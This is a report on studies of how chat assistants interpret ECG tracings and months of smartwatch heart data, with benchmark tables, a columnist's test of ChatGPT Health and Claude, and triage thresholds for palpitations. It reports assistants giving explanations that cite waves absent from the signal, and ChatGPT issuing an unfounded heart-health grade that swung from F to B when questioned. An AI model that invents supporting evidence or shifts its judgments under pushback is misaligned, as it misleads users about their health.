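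ChatGPT-5 did best, with 493 correct answers (78.3%), and ChatGPT-4 did worst, with 69.5%. A program that ignored the picture and always gave the most common answer to each question, such as "sinus rhythm" or "no block", would score 79%, higher than any of the assistants. Balanced accuracy was 61.8% for ChatGPT-5 and 50.1% for Claude Opus 4.1, compared with 50% for that program.

Of the 70 patients, 57 were in normal sinus rhythm. Claude Opus 4.1 answered the rhythm question correctly for 81.4% of the tracings, which is 57 out of 70, and its agreement with the cardiologists was no better than chance. A program that answered "sinus rhythm" every time would have had the same results.

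Nine patients had AF. Copilot and Claude Sonnet 4 each found one of them, a sensitivity of 11% (95% confidence interval about 2% to 44%). The other four assistants found none (95% confidence interval 0% to 30%). Nine cases are too few to rank the assistants on AF, but all six were far below the roughly 98% sensitivity that Apple reports for its watch software on tracings the software can classify.

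A "sinus rhythm" answer from an assistant with this sensitivity gives almost no reassurance. Of the 70 patients, 9 (12.9%) have AF. If an assistant correctly finds one of them and raises no false alarms, 8 of the 69 patients it calls normal (11.6%) still have AF.

The assistants also missed most of the other abnormalities, or found them only by raising many false alarms. For each abnormality, the table shows the most cases any one assistant found and how often that assistant reported it in patients who didn't have it.

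| Abnormality | Patients who had it | Most cases found | False alarms by that assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long QT interval (slow recovery of the ventricles, which can lead to dangerous arrhythmias) | 22 | 10 (ChatGPT-4) | 11 of 48 |
| ST shift suggesting poor blood supply to the heart | 14 | 3 (Gemini 2.5) | 13 of 56 |
| Premature ventricular beats | 10 | 1 (ChatGPT-5) | 0 of 60 |
| First-degree AV block | 9 | 2 (ChatGPT-4) | 4 of 61 |
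| Conduction block within the ventricles | 25 | 21 (ChatGPT-4) | 41 of 45 |
| Abnormal direction of the heart's impulse | 12 | 8 (ChatGPT-5) | 14 of 58 |

Copilot and Claude Sonnet 4 answered "no" to the ST question for every patient, so they scored 80% on it without finding any cases. By contrast, ChatGPT-4 reported a conduction block, which widens the spike, in 62 of the 70 patients. The paper speed may partly explain this, because the Göttingen hospital records at 50 millimetres per second, twice the usual speed in many countries, which makes every wave look twice as wide. The question included the speed, but an assistant that ignored it would mistake a normal spike for a wide one.

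Copilot typically began to answer after 3 seconds and ChatGPT-5 after more than four and a half minutes, although these delays depend partly on how busy the servers are.

### Five answers to the same tracing

Soubh and colleagues asked each question once, so they could not see whether an assistant would repeat its answer. Stelling and colleagues tested this in March 2026 by giving 13 ECGs to five newer assistants and asking the same questions about each tracing in five separate conversations. The assistants answered six multiple-choice questions and estimated the heart rate. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 75.6%.

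| Assistant | Correct multiple-choice answers | Agreement between runs (kappa) | Average heart-rate error (beats per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 5.0 | 64.9% | 0.03 | 31.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.6% | 0.51 | 17.5 |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 64.4% | 0.61 | 14.8 |
| Grok 4.1 | 58.2% | 0.20 | 46.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.3% | 0.73 | 19.2 |

Kappa measures consistency. It is 1 if an assistant gives the same answer every time, and about 0 if its answers agree no more often than they would by chance. ERNIE 5.0, made by the Chinese company Baidu, was the most accurate but had almost no consistency. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent but the least accurate, so it often repeated the same wrong answer.

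Asking a chat assistant again is a poor way to check its reading of an ECG. Stelling and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could read images, answered multiple-choice questions on 62 ECGs three times each. It was right at least once on 83.9% of the questions but right all three times on only 53.2%. On nearly a third of the questions, a user who asked three times would have received both right and wrong answers, with no way of knowing which to believe.

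Heart rate is about the simplest measurement on an ECG because it requires only the distance between spikes. If the true rate is 90 beats per minute, an error of 15 gives 75 or 105, and doctors would call 105 too fast. A watch displays the rate with its ECG result, so the user doesn't need an assistant to calculate it. But an assistant that can't judge the gaps between spikes well enough to calculate a rate is unlikely to recognize uneven gaps, the main sign of AF.

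This study was even smaller than the one in Göttingen. Asking each question five times about 13 tracings produced 65 answers, but these covered only 13 hearts, two of which had an irregular rhythm. Stelling and colleagues put the uncertainty at about 24 percentage points either way for an accuracy near 50%, so the order of the assistants in the table may be due to chance. Low kappa values can also mislead when one answer is much more common than the others, because chance agreement is then high. For example, ChatGPT-5.3 had a kappa of only 0.13 for rhythm even though 83.1% of its answers were correct. The researchers, who work mainly in plastic surgery departments, checked the reference readings themselves.

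### Comparison with software built to classify ECGs

Larger studies have used simpler tasks. In *Physiology-Aware CNN and Zero-Shot Multimodal LLMs for ECG Image Classification*, Ahammad, Abbott and Dorraki (2026) asked GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to label each of 1,488 ECGs as normal or abnormal and say how confident they were. About half were abnormal, and all the pictures used the more common speed of 25 millimetres per second. The researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a program gives a random abnormal tracing a higher abnormality score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the three models scored between 0.51 and 0.53. On pictures with a grid, GPT-5.2 flagged 83% of the abnormal tracings and about 83% of the normal ones.

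On the same test, four image classifiers scored between 0.92 and 0.94. These are much smaller programs that produce a label and cannot hold a conversation. Training on nearly 12,000 ECG pictures from the same hospital helped them, and their scores fell to about 0.85 on a separate collection. Still, they worked from pictures of 908 by 1,280 pixels, so shrinking a picture to that size leaves enough information to tell most normal ECGs from abnormal ones.

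Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison for heart attacks, using 928 ECG images from a cardiology institute in Pakistan, 239 of them from patients having a heart attack. GPT-4o (November 2024 version) found 36% of the heart attacks and correctly cleared 76% of the other patients. Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025 version) found 97% but correctly cleared only 6%, so it reported a heart attack in almost everyone. Overall accuracy was 66% for GPT-4o and 30% for Gemini, while a program that never reported a heart attack would have scored 74%. ECG Buddy, a dedicated program approved by South Korea's medical device regulator, reached 97% on all three measures. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with its maker, ARPI, so an independent test would be more convincing, though bias alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

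The same pattern appeared in children. Saraç, Paydaş and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of multimodal large language models for diagnostic accuracy*, tested the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-5.2), Gemini 3 and Copilot available in November 2025 on the ECGs of 264 patients at a Turkish children's clinic. AUCs for finding a significant abnormality ranged from 0.55 to 0.62. ChatGPT flagged 13 of the 22 children whose arrhythmia needed urgent treatment. Gemini flagged all 22, but it also flagged 76 of the 120 children with normal ECGs.

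The assistants in these studies differed more in how readily they reported a problem than in how well they could tell sick hearts from healthy ones. How readily an assistant reports a problem matters a great deal to users, but accuracy alone doesn't show it. An assistant that reassures nearly everyone and one that alarms nearly everyone may both score about 60%.

### Knowledge of the rules and sight of the waves

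Two benchmarks from 2026 separate what a model knows about ECGs from what it can find on a tracing. *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026) has more than 6,400 test cases built from two public ECG collections. They cover 17 diagnoses, including heart attacks, conduction blocks and premature beats, but not AF. Each case begins with a yes-or-no question about a diagnosis. The model must then name a criterion for the diagnosis, decide whether the tracing meets it, identify the leads and waves that show it, choose the right range for any measurement, and decide whether the evidence is sufficient. It repeats these steps for every finding the diagnosis requires.

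Two physicians took the same test on a sample of the cases. The table compares their results with those of Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 73 tracings from one of the collections.

| Step | Gemini 3 Flash | General practitioner | Internal medicine specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the right criterion | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Decide whether the tracing meets it | 61% | 90% | 93% |
| Identify the leads | 68% | 98% | 100% |
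| Locate the wave | 53% | 100% | 99% |
| Choose the right measurement range | 36% | 95% | 100% |
| Decide whether the evidence is sufficient | 67% | 87% | 92% |

Gemini identified which criterion to check almost as reliably as the physicians did, but it failed to check the criterion correctly. When the researchers supplied all the correct findings in words, Gemini 3 Flash reached the right diagnosis in 92% of the cases from this collection.

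No model got every step right in more than about 7% of cases, compared with 51% to 76% for the physicians. This measure is strict because an average case has about eight steps and one mistake fails the case. A model that got each step right 72% of the time would get about 7% of cases fully right, and a physician who was right 95% of the time would get about 66%. Random guessing would get about 0.2%.

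Oh and colleagues also swapped in a different patient's tracing. Gemini 3 Flash still completed 5.4% of the cases in the larger sample from the same collection, compared with 6.8% when it had the correct tracing. Its accuracy on the opening yes-or-no question dropped from 64% to 56%, close to guessing. The model therefore got a rough impression from the picture, and the rest of its reasoning came mostly from general knowledge and the wording of the questions. An explanation that lists leads and waves in the proper order isn't evidence that the model found them on the user's tracing.

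*How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* (Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2026) checked the explanations that models gave for their ECG readings. The study's software splits each explanation into separate claims, such as "the gaps between spikes are irregular", and writes a short program to test each claim against the recorded signal. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model tested, but only about 15% to 16% of its explanations had every claim correct. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly diagnosed a past or present heart attack in one patient, but supported the diagnosis with deep downward waves that the signal did not contain. Across models and tasks, how accurately the explanations described the signal was only weakly correlated with whether the final answer was right (0.18).

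The checking software also makes mistakes, so even a perfect explanation would sometimes fail. It fully confirmed only 67% of the notes that cardiologists had written, though that is still far above the score of 15%. The cardiologist was wrong in some of the failures, but most came from errors in marking where the waves begin and end.

The checking software runs on Claude Opus 4.5. With the raw signal, a tool that marks the waves, and the ability to write and run code, the same model confirmed 83% of the findings in cardiologists' notes. When the researchers reversed the findings, for example by changing "elevation" to "depression", it fully confirmed only 12% of the notes. The model's weakness with pictures therefore may not apply when it can measure the signal. A user who uploads a screenshot doesn't supply the raw signal and can't easily tell whether an assistant has measured anything.

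Lee and colleagues had two experienced clinicians judge the explanations that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave for their ECG diagnoses. They chose 40 explanations by GPT-4o, half for correct diagnoses and half for incorrect ones. Only 2 of the 40 were fully correct, and 23 were entirely wrong. At least 18 of the 20 correct diagnoses therefore came with an explanation that was partly or entirely wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, with 12 of 37 explanations fully correct, but 20 were entirely wrong.

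### Language models trained on ECGs

Some researchers have tried to combine a chat assistant's flexibility with a classifier's training. PULSE-7B is a small language model trained on about 1.2 million questions and answers about ECG pictures. The review *Large language models in medical time series analysis* (2026) lists its accuracy on ECG questions as 73.8%. When Soubh and colleagues tested it on their 70 hospital ECGs in January 2026, its balanced accuracy was 64.4%, slightly above ChatGPT-5's 61.8%. That rose to 69.2% with a shorter question worded like a request for a cardiologist's impression. With the short question, its balanced accuracy for AF was 80.9%, far higher than the general assistants', but the test again included only nine AF cases.

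Training a model on ECGs does not guarantee accurate readings. A second specialised model, ECG-Instruct-Llama, flagged 93% of the patients with ST shifts but correctly cleared only 18% of those without them. Soubh and colleagues suspect that such models do worse on real hospital tracings partly because they were trained on computer-generated images.

Specialised models can also be sensitive to wording. In the benchmark by Oh and colleagues, the model ECG-R1 answered 80% to 86% of the opening yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 64% to 68% for GPT-5.2. ECG-R1 was trained on the same two collections that supplied the test cases, which probably raised its score. When the researchers gave it all the correct findings and asked for a diagnosis, its accuracy fell to about 23% because it kept choosing the option that more findings were needed. Without that option, it was right about 90% of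 the time. Consumers phrase questions about ECGs in many ways, so a model that depends on familiar phrasing would be hard to offer to them.

*ECG-LLM* (Selivanov, Jungmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained to work directly with the electrical signal rather than pictures, using 679,112 ECGs from 186,409 patients. In a test on 1,000 ECGs, the model was strongest on heart rate, the gaps between spikes and the width of the spike, and weaker on the timing of the atria. It needs a 12-lead recording, so it can't yet help someone with a watch. A similar model for single-lead signals would need access to the watch's recording, which ChatGPT may not receive from Apple Health.

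### How far the results apply to a watch tracing

A watch tracing could be easier for an assistant to read than a hospital ECG because it has only one lead and the usual question is whether the rhythm is atrial fibrillation, which can be identified largely from the gaps between spikes. It could also be harder because the tracing is noisier, its P waves may be small, and the assistant has no other lead to compare.

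One lead contains enough information for a good reader to identify the heart rhythm. *Comparative analysis of 6-lead and single-lead consumer-grade electrocardiograms* reported that single-lead tracings from consumer devices gave the correct rhythm in 96.9% of recordings, against 98.6% for six leads. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Wearable ECG Devices for Atrial Fibrillation and ST-Segment Changes*, a systematic review, describes a 2022 study of patients awaiting electric shock treatment for AF, in which physician review cut the share of first Apple Watch recordings left unclassified from 27.9% to 1.6%. People are especially likely to show unclassified tracings to a chat assistant, and testing assistants on them would be easy.

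Test images also differ from users' tracings in their printed text. Soubh et al. and Lee et al. removed all printed interpretation from their images, but a tracing exported from a watch app usually includes the software's own result, such as "sinus rhythm", and the average heart rate. An assistant can repeat that result, and the user may mistake the answer for a second opinion. When the result is "inconclusive", the assistant can rely only on the waveform.

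The text a user types can matter as much as the ECG image. Stelling and colleagues cite a study of 150 ECGs in which GPT-4 interpreted 19% correctly from the image alone and 45% when it also had clinical details about the patient. For acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart muscle, its accuracy rose from 10% to 70%. Doctors also use such details, but an improvement this large suggests that GPT-4 was basing much of the diagnosis on them. A user who writes "my watch says I have AF" may therefore get an answer that agrees with the watch, whatever the tracing shows. None of these studies tested whether that happens.

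The researchers used fixed questions, which make assistants easier to compare but may not show their best or usual performance. Soubh and colleagues wrote a long, detailed prompt because short ones had often produced incomplete answers in a trial run, so ordinary users might get worse results. In another study that Stelling and colleagues cite, GPT-4o's accuracy at telling normal from abnormal ECGs rose from 53–63% to 83% when the researchers included labelled example tracings in the prompt, which few members of the public have.

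Newer models may well read tracings better. In the Göttingen test, ChatGPT-5 beat ChatGPT-4 by nearly nine percentage points. In the benchmark by Oh and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash answered 64% of one set of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 58% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newest assistants in any of these studies, which Stelling and colleagues tested in March 2026, predate the GPT-6 models that ChatGPT now uses, so none of the studies measured how well those models read an ECG.

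Users may not know which model has read their tracing. Soubh and colleagues also tried to test Grok 4 through the search service Perplexity, but had to discard the results after Perplexity disclosed that a fault had sent some of the questions to ChatGPT-4 without notifying users.

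## How chat assistants interpret months of heart-rate and fitness data

When a user asks about months of heart data, the assistant receives a long table of dates and numbers, with no tracing. The newest models look up and add such numbers almost perfectly. They are less reliable at explaining what the numbers mean for the heart, because they then have to decide which figures to trust and what to compare them with.

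### From a table to a judgement

To answer a question such as "Am I getting fitter?", a chat assistant needs the user's records. *AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes two common ways to supply them: software can put the whole record into the model's input, or it can let the model request parts of it, such as daily resting heart rate for the past 90 days. In the paper's tests, 45 days of one person's daily figures took up about 11,600 characters. Ten years at that rate would fill about 940,000 characters, roughly two novels, even without the individual readings behind each daily figure. An app may therefore send only part of a long history, or monthly averages that hide a bad week.

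The assistant then calculates the result, either by writing and running a short program or by generating an answer directly from the numbers in its input. An answer generated directly, such as "your average was 61", may be only a plausible number. Models are more accurate when they work through the arithmetic in text, but each extra step can introduce an error.

An average means little unless it is compared with the user's own past or with similar people. The AskWearables tool compares users with their own past, taking the last 28 usable days from the same device and treating the middle half of the values as usual for that person. *Inter- and intraindividual variability in daily resting heart rate* examined how resting heart rate varies with age, sex, body mass index, sleep and time of year in 92,457 adults. An assistant that doesn't know a user's age and sex cannot choose the right group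 for comparison.

Finally, the model writes a judgement, usually with no fixed formula for which measures to highlight or how much concern to express.

### The Washington Post test

In January 2026 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, connected a decade of Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements, to the early version of ChatGPT Health. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the full column as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*.

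Fowler first asked for advice and warning signs. ChatGPT suggested that he talk to a doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate, and praised his sleep and activity. He then asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, and got an F. When he questioned the grade, ChatGPT apologised, described the grade as a blunt readout from device data alone, and offered a more useful score if he connected his medical records. After he connected them, the grade rose to a D. He asked again several times and got grades from F to B.

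Fowler's doctor rejected the F grade and said Fowler's risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurance probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to prove the AI wrong. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute who has written widely on the promise of AI in medicine, called the analysis "baseless". He worried that such analyses would frighten healthy people and falsely reassure unhealthy ones.

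Anthropic let Claude use health data a few days after ChatGPT Health appeared. Claude gave Fowler a C, and its grades stayed between C and B- on repeated tries. Those grades varied less than ChatGPT's, but Claude relied on some of the same figures that Topol found questionable.

OpenAI told Fowler it could not reproduce the wild swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh connected sources slightly differently between conversations, and that it was working on more stable answers before a wider release. Ashley Alexander, an OpenAI vice president, said the product had custom code to organise personal health data and put it in context. Anthropic said that it had no separate health version of Claude, that Claude could offer only general context, and that chatbot answers inherently vary. Both companies said their assistants can't replace doctors or provide diagnoses. Apple said it had not worked directly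 with either company.

A US health official gave a much more positive account that same week. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* reports a talk by Amy Gleason, an adviser to the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes. Gleason's 27-year-old daughter, Morgan, has juvenile dermatomyositis, a rare autoimmune disease. She had been turned down for a trial of a treatment made from engineered immune cells because her records also listed ulcerative colitis. Morgan uploaded her records to ChatGPT Health and asked for another trial. It suggested the same one, on the grounds that she probably had a different, slower form of colitis that the trial did not exclude. It also found an old tonsil biopsy report with a recommendation to check for autoimmune disease, which Gleason said everyone had missed.

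The two accounts are compatible because the tasks were different. Morgan's records were largely documents, and a trial doctor could check ChatGPT's suggestion against the biopsies and the entry rules. Fowler asked for a single grade on a scale that doesn't exist. He too liked ChatGPT for making charts and for narrow questions, such as how his activity changed after he had children. Gleason said people should use these tools together with a clinician. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, and spoke on the same panel, expected the eventual tools for patients to be more specialised than generic ChatGPT.

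Fowler's test covers one man and an early product that now uses newer models. But most of the faults came from how the assistants used the data, and a better model could repeat them.

### Why the grades were unsound

ChatGPT had Fowler's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, but it based much of its negative assessment on VO2 max, which a watch can only estimate. Independent researchers have found that Apple's estimates are 13% too low on average. With that error, a person whose true figure is 42 would see about 36.5. Ten years of readings do not correct this, because averaging reduces random errors but not constant ones.

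ChatGPT also emphasised heart rate variability, which Topol said should not be the main driver of such an assessment. WVU Today's *WVU research shows smart watch and clinical testing measures differ* (2024) reports that a watch's figure differs from a clinic's. Clinical norms may therefore not apply to watch data.

Across conversations, ChatGPT kept losing Fowler's age, sex and some recent vital signs. It sometimes did not use blood tests it could access. Age alone can change whether a fitness result is good or poor. A VO2 max of 38 is well below average for a 25-year-old man but about average or better for a 55-year-old man.

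The largest mistake was to give a grade at all. Doctors estimate heart risk with formulas that researchers have checked against the later health of large numbers of people. Their inputs usually include age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and smoking. ChatGPT had no such formula for turning watch data into a letter grade. It declined to estimate when Fowler would die, so it could have declined this request too, or answered with his blood pressure and cholesterol and explained why a grade would mislead. Fowler's doctor responded by ordering another blood test that included lipoprotein(a), a fat-carrying particle linked to heart disease. Neither assistant had suggested the test, although MedCity News asked whether a patient at such low risk needed it.

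Topol told Fowler that interpreting this data requires a dedicated model that allows for noise and connects the data to people's later health. Google researchers have taken a step in that direction. *A personal health large language model for sleep and fitness coaching* (Belyaeva, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Gemini tuned for those two subjects, not for detecting heart disease.

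Watch makers now offer summary scores too. Apple (2026) has introduced Health Age, which shows how a wearer's figures compare with their age and can use VO2 max, resting heart rate, sleep and heart rate variability. A fixed formula should at least give the same score each time for the same data. But if an assistant repeats that score to a user, it is still subject to the weaknesses of the measurements used to calculate it.

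### How a new watch can look like a faster heart

When Fowler asked ChatGPT to chart his heart rate over the decade, he saw big swings in his resting heart rate whenever he got a new Apple Watch. Apple says it keeps improving these measurements, but ChatGPT treated the swings as information about his health.

In a made-up example, a woman's resting heart rate stays the same for 12 weeks, but her recorded rate rises by about four beats per minute after week 6 because she switches to a watch that reads higher.

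| Data used | Weekly average resting heart rate | Mean | Fitted trend per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old watch, weeks 1–6 | 58, 59, 57, 58, 59, 57 | 58 | −0.1 |
| New watch, weeks 7–12 | 62, 61, 63, 62, 61, 63 | 62 | +0.1 |
| All 12 weeks together | All of the above | 60 | +0.5 |

A straight line through all 12 weeks rises by half a beat a week. If it continued, her resting heart rate would go from 62 to 88 within a year. An assistant that ran a program would correctly calculate the same slope.

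Grouping the readings by device before fitting a trend shows whether the change of watch could explain the rise. Here the trend within each watch is almost flat, and the whole rise falls in the week she switched. The new watch is therefore the most likely cause, but this doesn't prove it, since she might have stopped training or started a new medicine that same week. Wearing both watches for two weeks would show whether they read differently. If the new one reads four beats higher over the same nights, she can subtract four from its readings. If she no longer has the old watch, she can count her resting pulse for a minute and compare it with the new watch's reading.

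An assistant can account for a change of device only if the records name the device. *Using Free-Living Heart Rate Data as an Objective Method* recommends that researchers report the device, its internal software version and its sampling rate. The AskWearables tool restarts a person's baseline after a change of device and attaches a warning to its answer. It then needs at least 14 days of good data before it compares again. OpenAI's help page on connected health data describes no such safeguard, so a new watch could set off one of ChatGPT's unprompted updates about health trends.

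Differences between devices are often smaller than four beats per minute. *Validation of nocturnal resting heart rate and heart rate variability* compared several wearables with a reference over hundreds of nights in 13 people. A Polar watch averaged almost exactly the reference value, and the WHOOP 4.0 band read 1.4 beats low, so someone who switched from the band to the watch would see a rise of about 1.4 beats. A software update can matter as much as a new device. In the Apple support forum thread *Elevated Resting Heart Rate on Apple Watch after watchOS 11.2 update*, one user reported a resting rate between 59 and 63 for six years, on every model from Series 5 to Series 10, until an update changed it. This is an anecdote, but grouping readings by watch would miss such a shift because the watch stayed the same.

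Heart rate variability is even easier to misread, because devices calculate it in different ways. One common statistic, SDNN, measures how far the gaps between beats spread around their average, while another, RMSSD, measures how much each gap differs from the next. For gaps of 0.80, 0.82, 0.79 and 0.81 seconds, SDNN is about 13 milliseconds and RMSSD about 24. According to the5krunner's *Apple Watch Series 12 and Ultra 4* (2026), Apple now supplies both, depending on the data source. An assistant that combined SDNN and RMSSD readings in one chart could wrongly report that the user's variability had nearly doubled.

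Heart data for a past period may change from one download to the next. Beiwe's *Exporting the same data from a wearable twice* describes researchers who downloaded heart rate variability for the same past period twice and got strikingly different figures. JP Onnela, a biostatistician at Harvard, attributed such inconsistencies to changing algorithms. According to AppleInsider, Apple replied that it does not apply algorithm changes to past data, which leaves the difference unexplained. If a new algorithm applies only from the day of the update, the series may jump on that day.

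### Whether running code reduces the errors

For simple lookups, a model that reads the data directly is about as accurate as a separate query program. *A Task-Oriented Multi-Agent Framework for Complex Wearable Health Analysis* (2026) tested 1,500 requests for exact values, and the model got 97.9% right while the query program got 98.3%.

Kodathala and colleagues set harder questions in November 2026. They generated 45 days of data for ten simulated people, so they knew every true value. They also built in problems that occur in real exports, such as missing days, steps counted by both a phone and a watch, and a change of device. Nine models answered 100 questions about totals, averages and trends, using three methods: reading the whole table, fetching data with tools, or using the researchers' own tool, which calculates the answer with tested code.

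| Model | Reading the table | Fetching data | Answer calculated by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 82% | 87% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 44% | 98% |

Calculating with code made the weaker models much more accurate, but the two best models had little left to gain. Most of Gemini's errors with the table came from running out of space before it gave an answer. The hardest question across all nine models was whether heart rate variability had risen, fallen or stayed flat over four weeks. The models were right 44% of the time when reading the table and 100% of the time with the tool. That gap somewhat overstates the tool's advantage, because the answer key and the tool used much the same rule to identify a trend. When the data included a change of device, accuracy was 83% from the table and 99% with the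 tool, but the models were never asked whether a shift came from the body or the watch.

Models also gave more consistent answers when they used code. When six of the models answered two sleep questions about each person five times, all five answers matched in 49% of cases when the models worked from the table and 86% when they used the tool. Each question had one correct answer, so some of the variation that Fowler saw may arise when a model reads the data or calculates from it, before it interprets the results.

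The tool did worse on a public set of questions that its makers had not designed. Models using it answered 50% correctly, compared with 56% for models reading the table, and GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 65% to 45%. Some questions asked how many days met a condition, but the tool released only a yes or no. In other cases it withheld heart rate because the user's permission covered only resting heart rate. Some of the benchmark's answers were also odd, such as counting "the last 7 days" as eight. After the researchers revised the tool, it matched the table at 55% on a new set of questions, in a test limited to six freely available models.

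Real records are harder to interpret. *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, has 4,084 ten-option questions about 200 real people, based on blood tests and up to 500 days of wearable data. Fourteen models scored between 19.6% and 72.9%, compared with 10% for guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 60.2%. GPT-5.4 scored 51.2%, and 71.3% when it could run Python code. Nearly all of that gain came on questions that required calculation, where its score rose from 45.0% to 72.9%. On questions of medical interpretation, its score rose only from 63.5% to 68.1%. When the model was given chart images instead of numbers, its score fell to 37% or less.

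In the benchmark, models also sometimes answered from general knowledge instead of the user's data. Some pairs of measurements, such as steps and calories burned in activity, always move together. Others, such as resting heart rate and stress level, are linked only in some people, so a model has to check the user's records. GPT-5.4 correctly judged 63% of the predictable pairs but only 15% of the others, although the links were equally strong. A user who asks why their resting pulse is up may therefore get an explanation based on people in general rather than on their data.

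*The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google research system with three components. The first turns a question into a written analysis plan, then writes Python code and corrects it when it fails. The second supplies medical knowledge, and the third does the coaching. The researchers compared the first component with the plain Gemini 2.0 model on the same questions. The component scored 66.5% on whether its plans checked for enough usable data, against 5.3% for the plain model. Its code passed 75.5% of tests at the first attempt, against 58.4% for the plain model, and 79.0% after corrections. Gemini 2.0 is now an old model, but even the specialised component often did not check for enough usable data, the check that would matter most to someone with a patchy record.

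Code can also do the arithmetic correctly and still give a misleading result. *Five-Second Heart Rate*, a developer's article on Apple's heart data, reports that the watch has tried to store one background reading every five minutes, but one every five seconds during a workout. An hour's run can then add 720 readings, while the other 23 hours add at most 276. If the wearer's pulse is 150 on the run and 65 the rest of the day, averaging every stored reading gives 126. Weighting each hour equally gives 69, which is the average pulse over the whole day.

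Google's researchers also asked five clinicians to judge health summaries that their medical component had written for 30 real participants. The clinicians rated 65% of these summaries useful or very useful, compared with 30% of the plain model's. They saw little or no potential for harm in 83%, mild harm in 15%, and moderate to severe harm in 2%.

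## When a heart question should go to a clinician, and whether assistants say so

Wrong advice about how soon to get help can be fatal, a more serious harm than worrying a healthy person with a wrong trend line. In tests published in 2026, chat assistants recognised textbook emergencies well but were less reliable on emergencies that were still developing. An older experiment with real people suggests that good advice loses much of its value when users have to describe the problem themselves.

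### What needs help now and what can wait

Palpitations are a feeling that the heart is racing, fluttering or thumping. Health services judge their urgency mostly by what else is happening, not by the pulse rate. The NHS's *Heart palpitations* and the Northern Ireland government's *Heart palpitations and ectopic beats*, on its nidirect site, advise the public. Criteria for doctors come from the Victorian Department of Health in Australia, NHS Scotland, the English NHS document *Palpitations pathway*, and Kernow CCG, the former NHS body that bought care for Cornwall.

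| How soon | Signs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency services or emergency department, now | Palpitations that are happening now and do not stop, or palpitations with chest pain, breathlessness, faintness or fainting | NHS, nidirect, Victorian Department of Health |
| Urgent assessment | A past blackout, known heart disease that no specialist is following, or a family history of sudden cardiac death under 40 | *Palpitations pathway* |
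| Urgent referral or admission | Fainting during exertion or while lying down | Kernow CCG |
| GP appointment | Feeling well, but the palpitations keep coming back, last more than a few minutes, or occur in someone with a heart condition or a family history of heart problems | NHS |
| Can usually wait | Palpitations that pass quickly and happen only occasionally | nidirect |

NHS Scotland says doctors can generally manage thumping beats, flutters of under 20 seconds or a single episode of palpitations without further tests. It lists pregnancy and palpitations brought on by exercise among the risk factors.

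An AF alert in someone who feels well matches none of the emergency signs. It still calls for an appointment, because only a clinician's reading of an ECG can confirm AF.

The symptoms are harder to sort than the table suggests. *10 steps before your refer for palpitations*, an article for doctors in the British Journal of Cardiology, explains that a premature beat can cause brief breathlessness, while lasting breathlessness can mean that a fast arrhythmia is causing heart failure. Someone who types "I get breathless with it" could mean either, so an assistant has to ask how long the breathlessness lasts.

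### How small a risk justifies a visit

An assistant usually can't tell whether a user is seriously ill, so it has to base its advice on the probability p that they are. C is the burden of a needless visit, including money, time and worry, and B is the harm that timely care prevents if the illness is real.

If the assistant recommends a visit, it imposes the cost C on the people who are well, an average of (1 − p) × C per person. If it recommends staying at home, the people who are ill lose B, an average of p × B. A visit is the better advice when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

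p > C / (B + C)

If B is 200 times C, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. Among 1,000 people with a 1% risk, 10 are ill. Sending all 1,000 to a doctor causes a loss of 990 C in needless visits and avoids a loss of 2,000 C. At a risk of 0.2%, 2 are ill, so sending everyone causes a loss of 998 C and avoids a loss of only 400 C.

The ratio of 200 is an assumption, and it varies with the person and the kind of visit. If an uninsured patient's needless visit costs three times as much, the threshold rises to about 1.5%. For an emergency department visit, B is only the extra loss avoided by going tonight instead of next week. If untreated AF carried a 4% yearly risk of stroke, a week's delay would add a risk of about 0.08%, so an alert without symptoms rarely justifies a night in hospital. Chest pain is more urgent because heart muscle can die within hours.

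The same arithmetic shows how accurate an assistant must be before its reassurance should keep anyone at home. Among 1,000 users with a 2% risk of serious illness, 20 would be seriously ill. An assistant that recognised half of the ill and correctly cleared 90% of the others would reassure 10 ill people and 882 healthy ones. The risk among those it reassured would be 1.1%, still above the threshold, so they should see a doctor. If it recognised 80% of the ill, the remaining risk would be 0.45%, just below the threshold.

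Chat assistants answer in prose and seldom give a usable probability. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 models that assign a probability to each level of urgency. The best model classified 72.1% of 233 invented cases correctly and had an AUC of 0.87 for recognising emergencies early. With a 5% error margin, it could decide for about half of users whether they had an emergency. If that margin meant that 5% of the people it cleared had emergencies, the error rate would be ten times what a 0.5% threshold allows. Bontrup concludes that such models could shorten a symptom assessment but should not replace existing triage software.

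### ChatGPT Health and the heart cases

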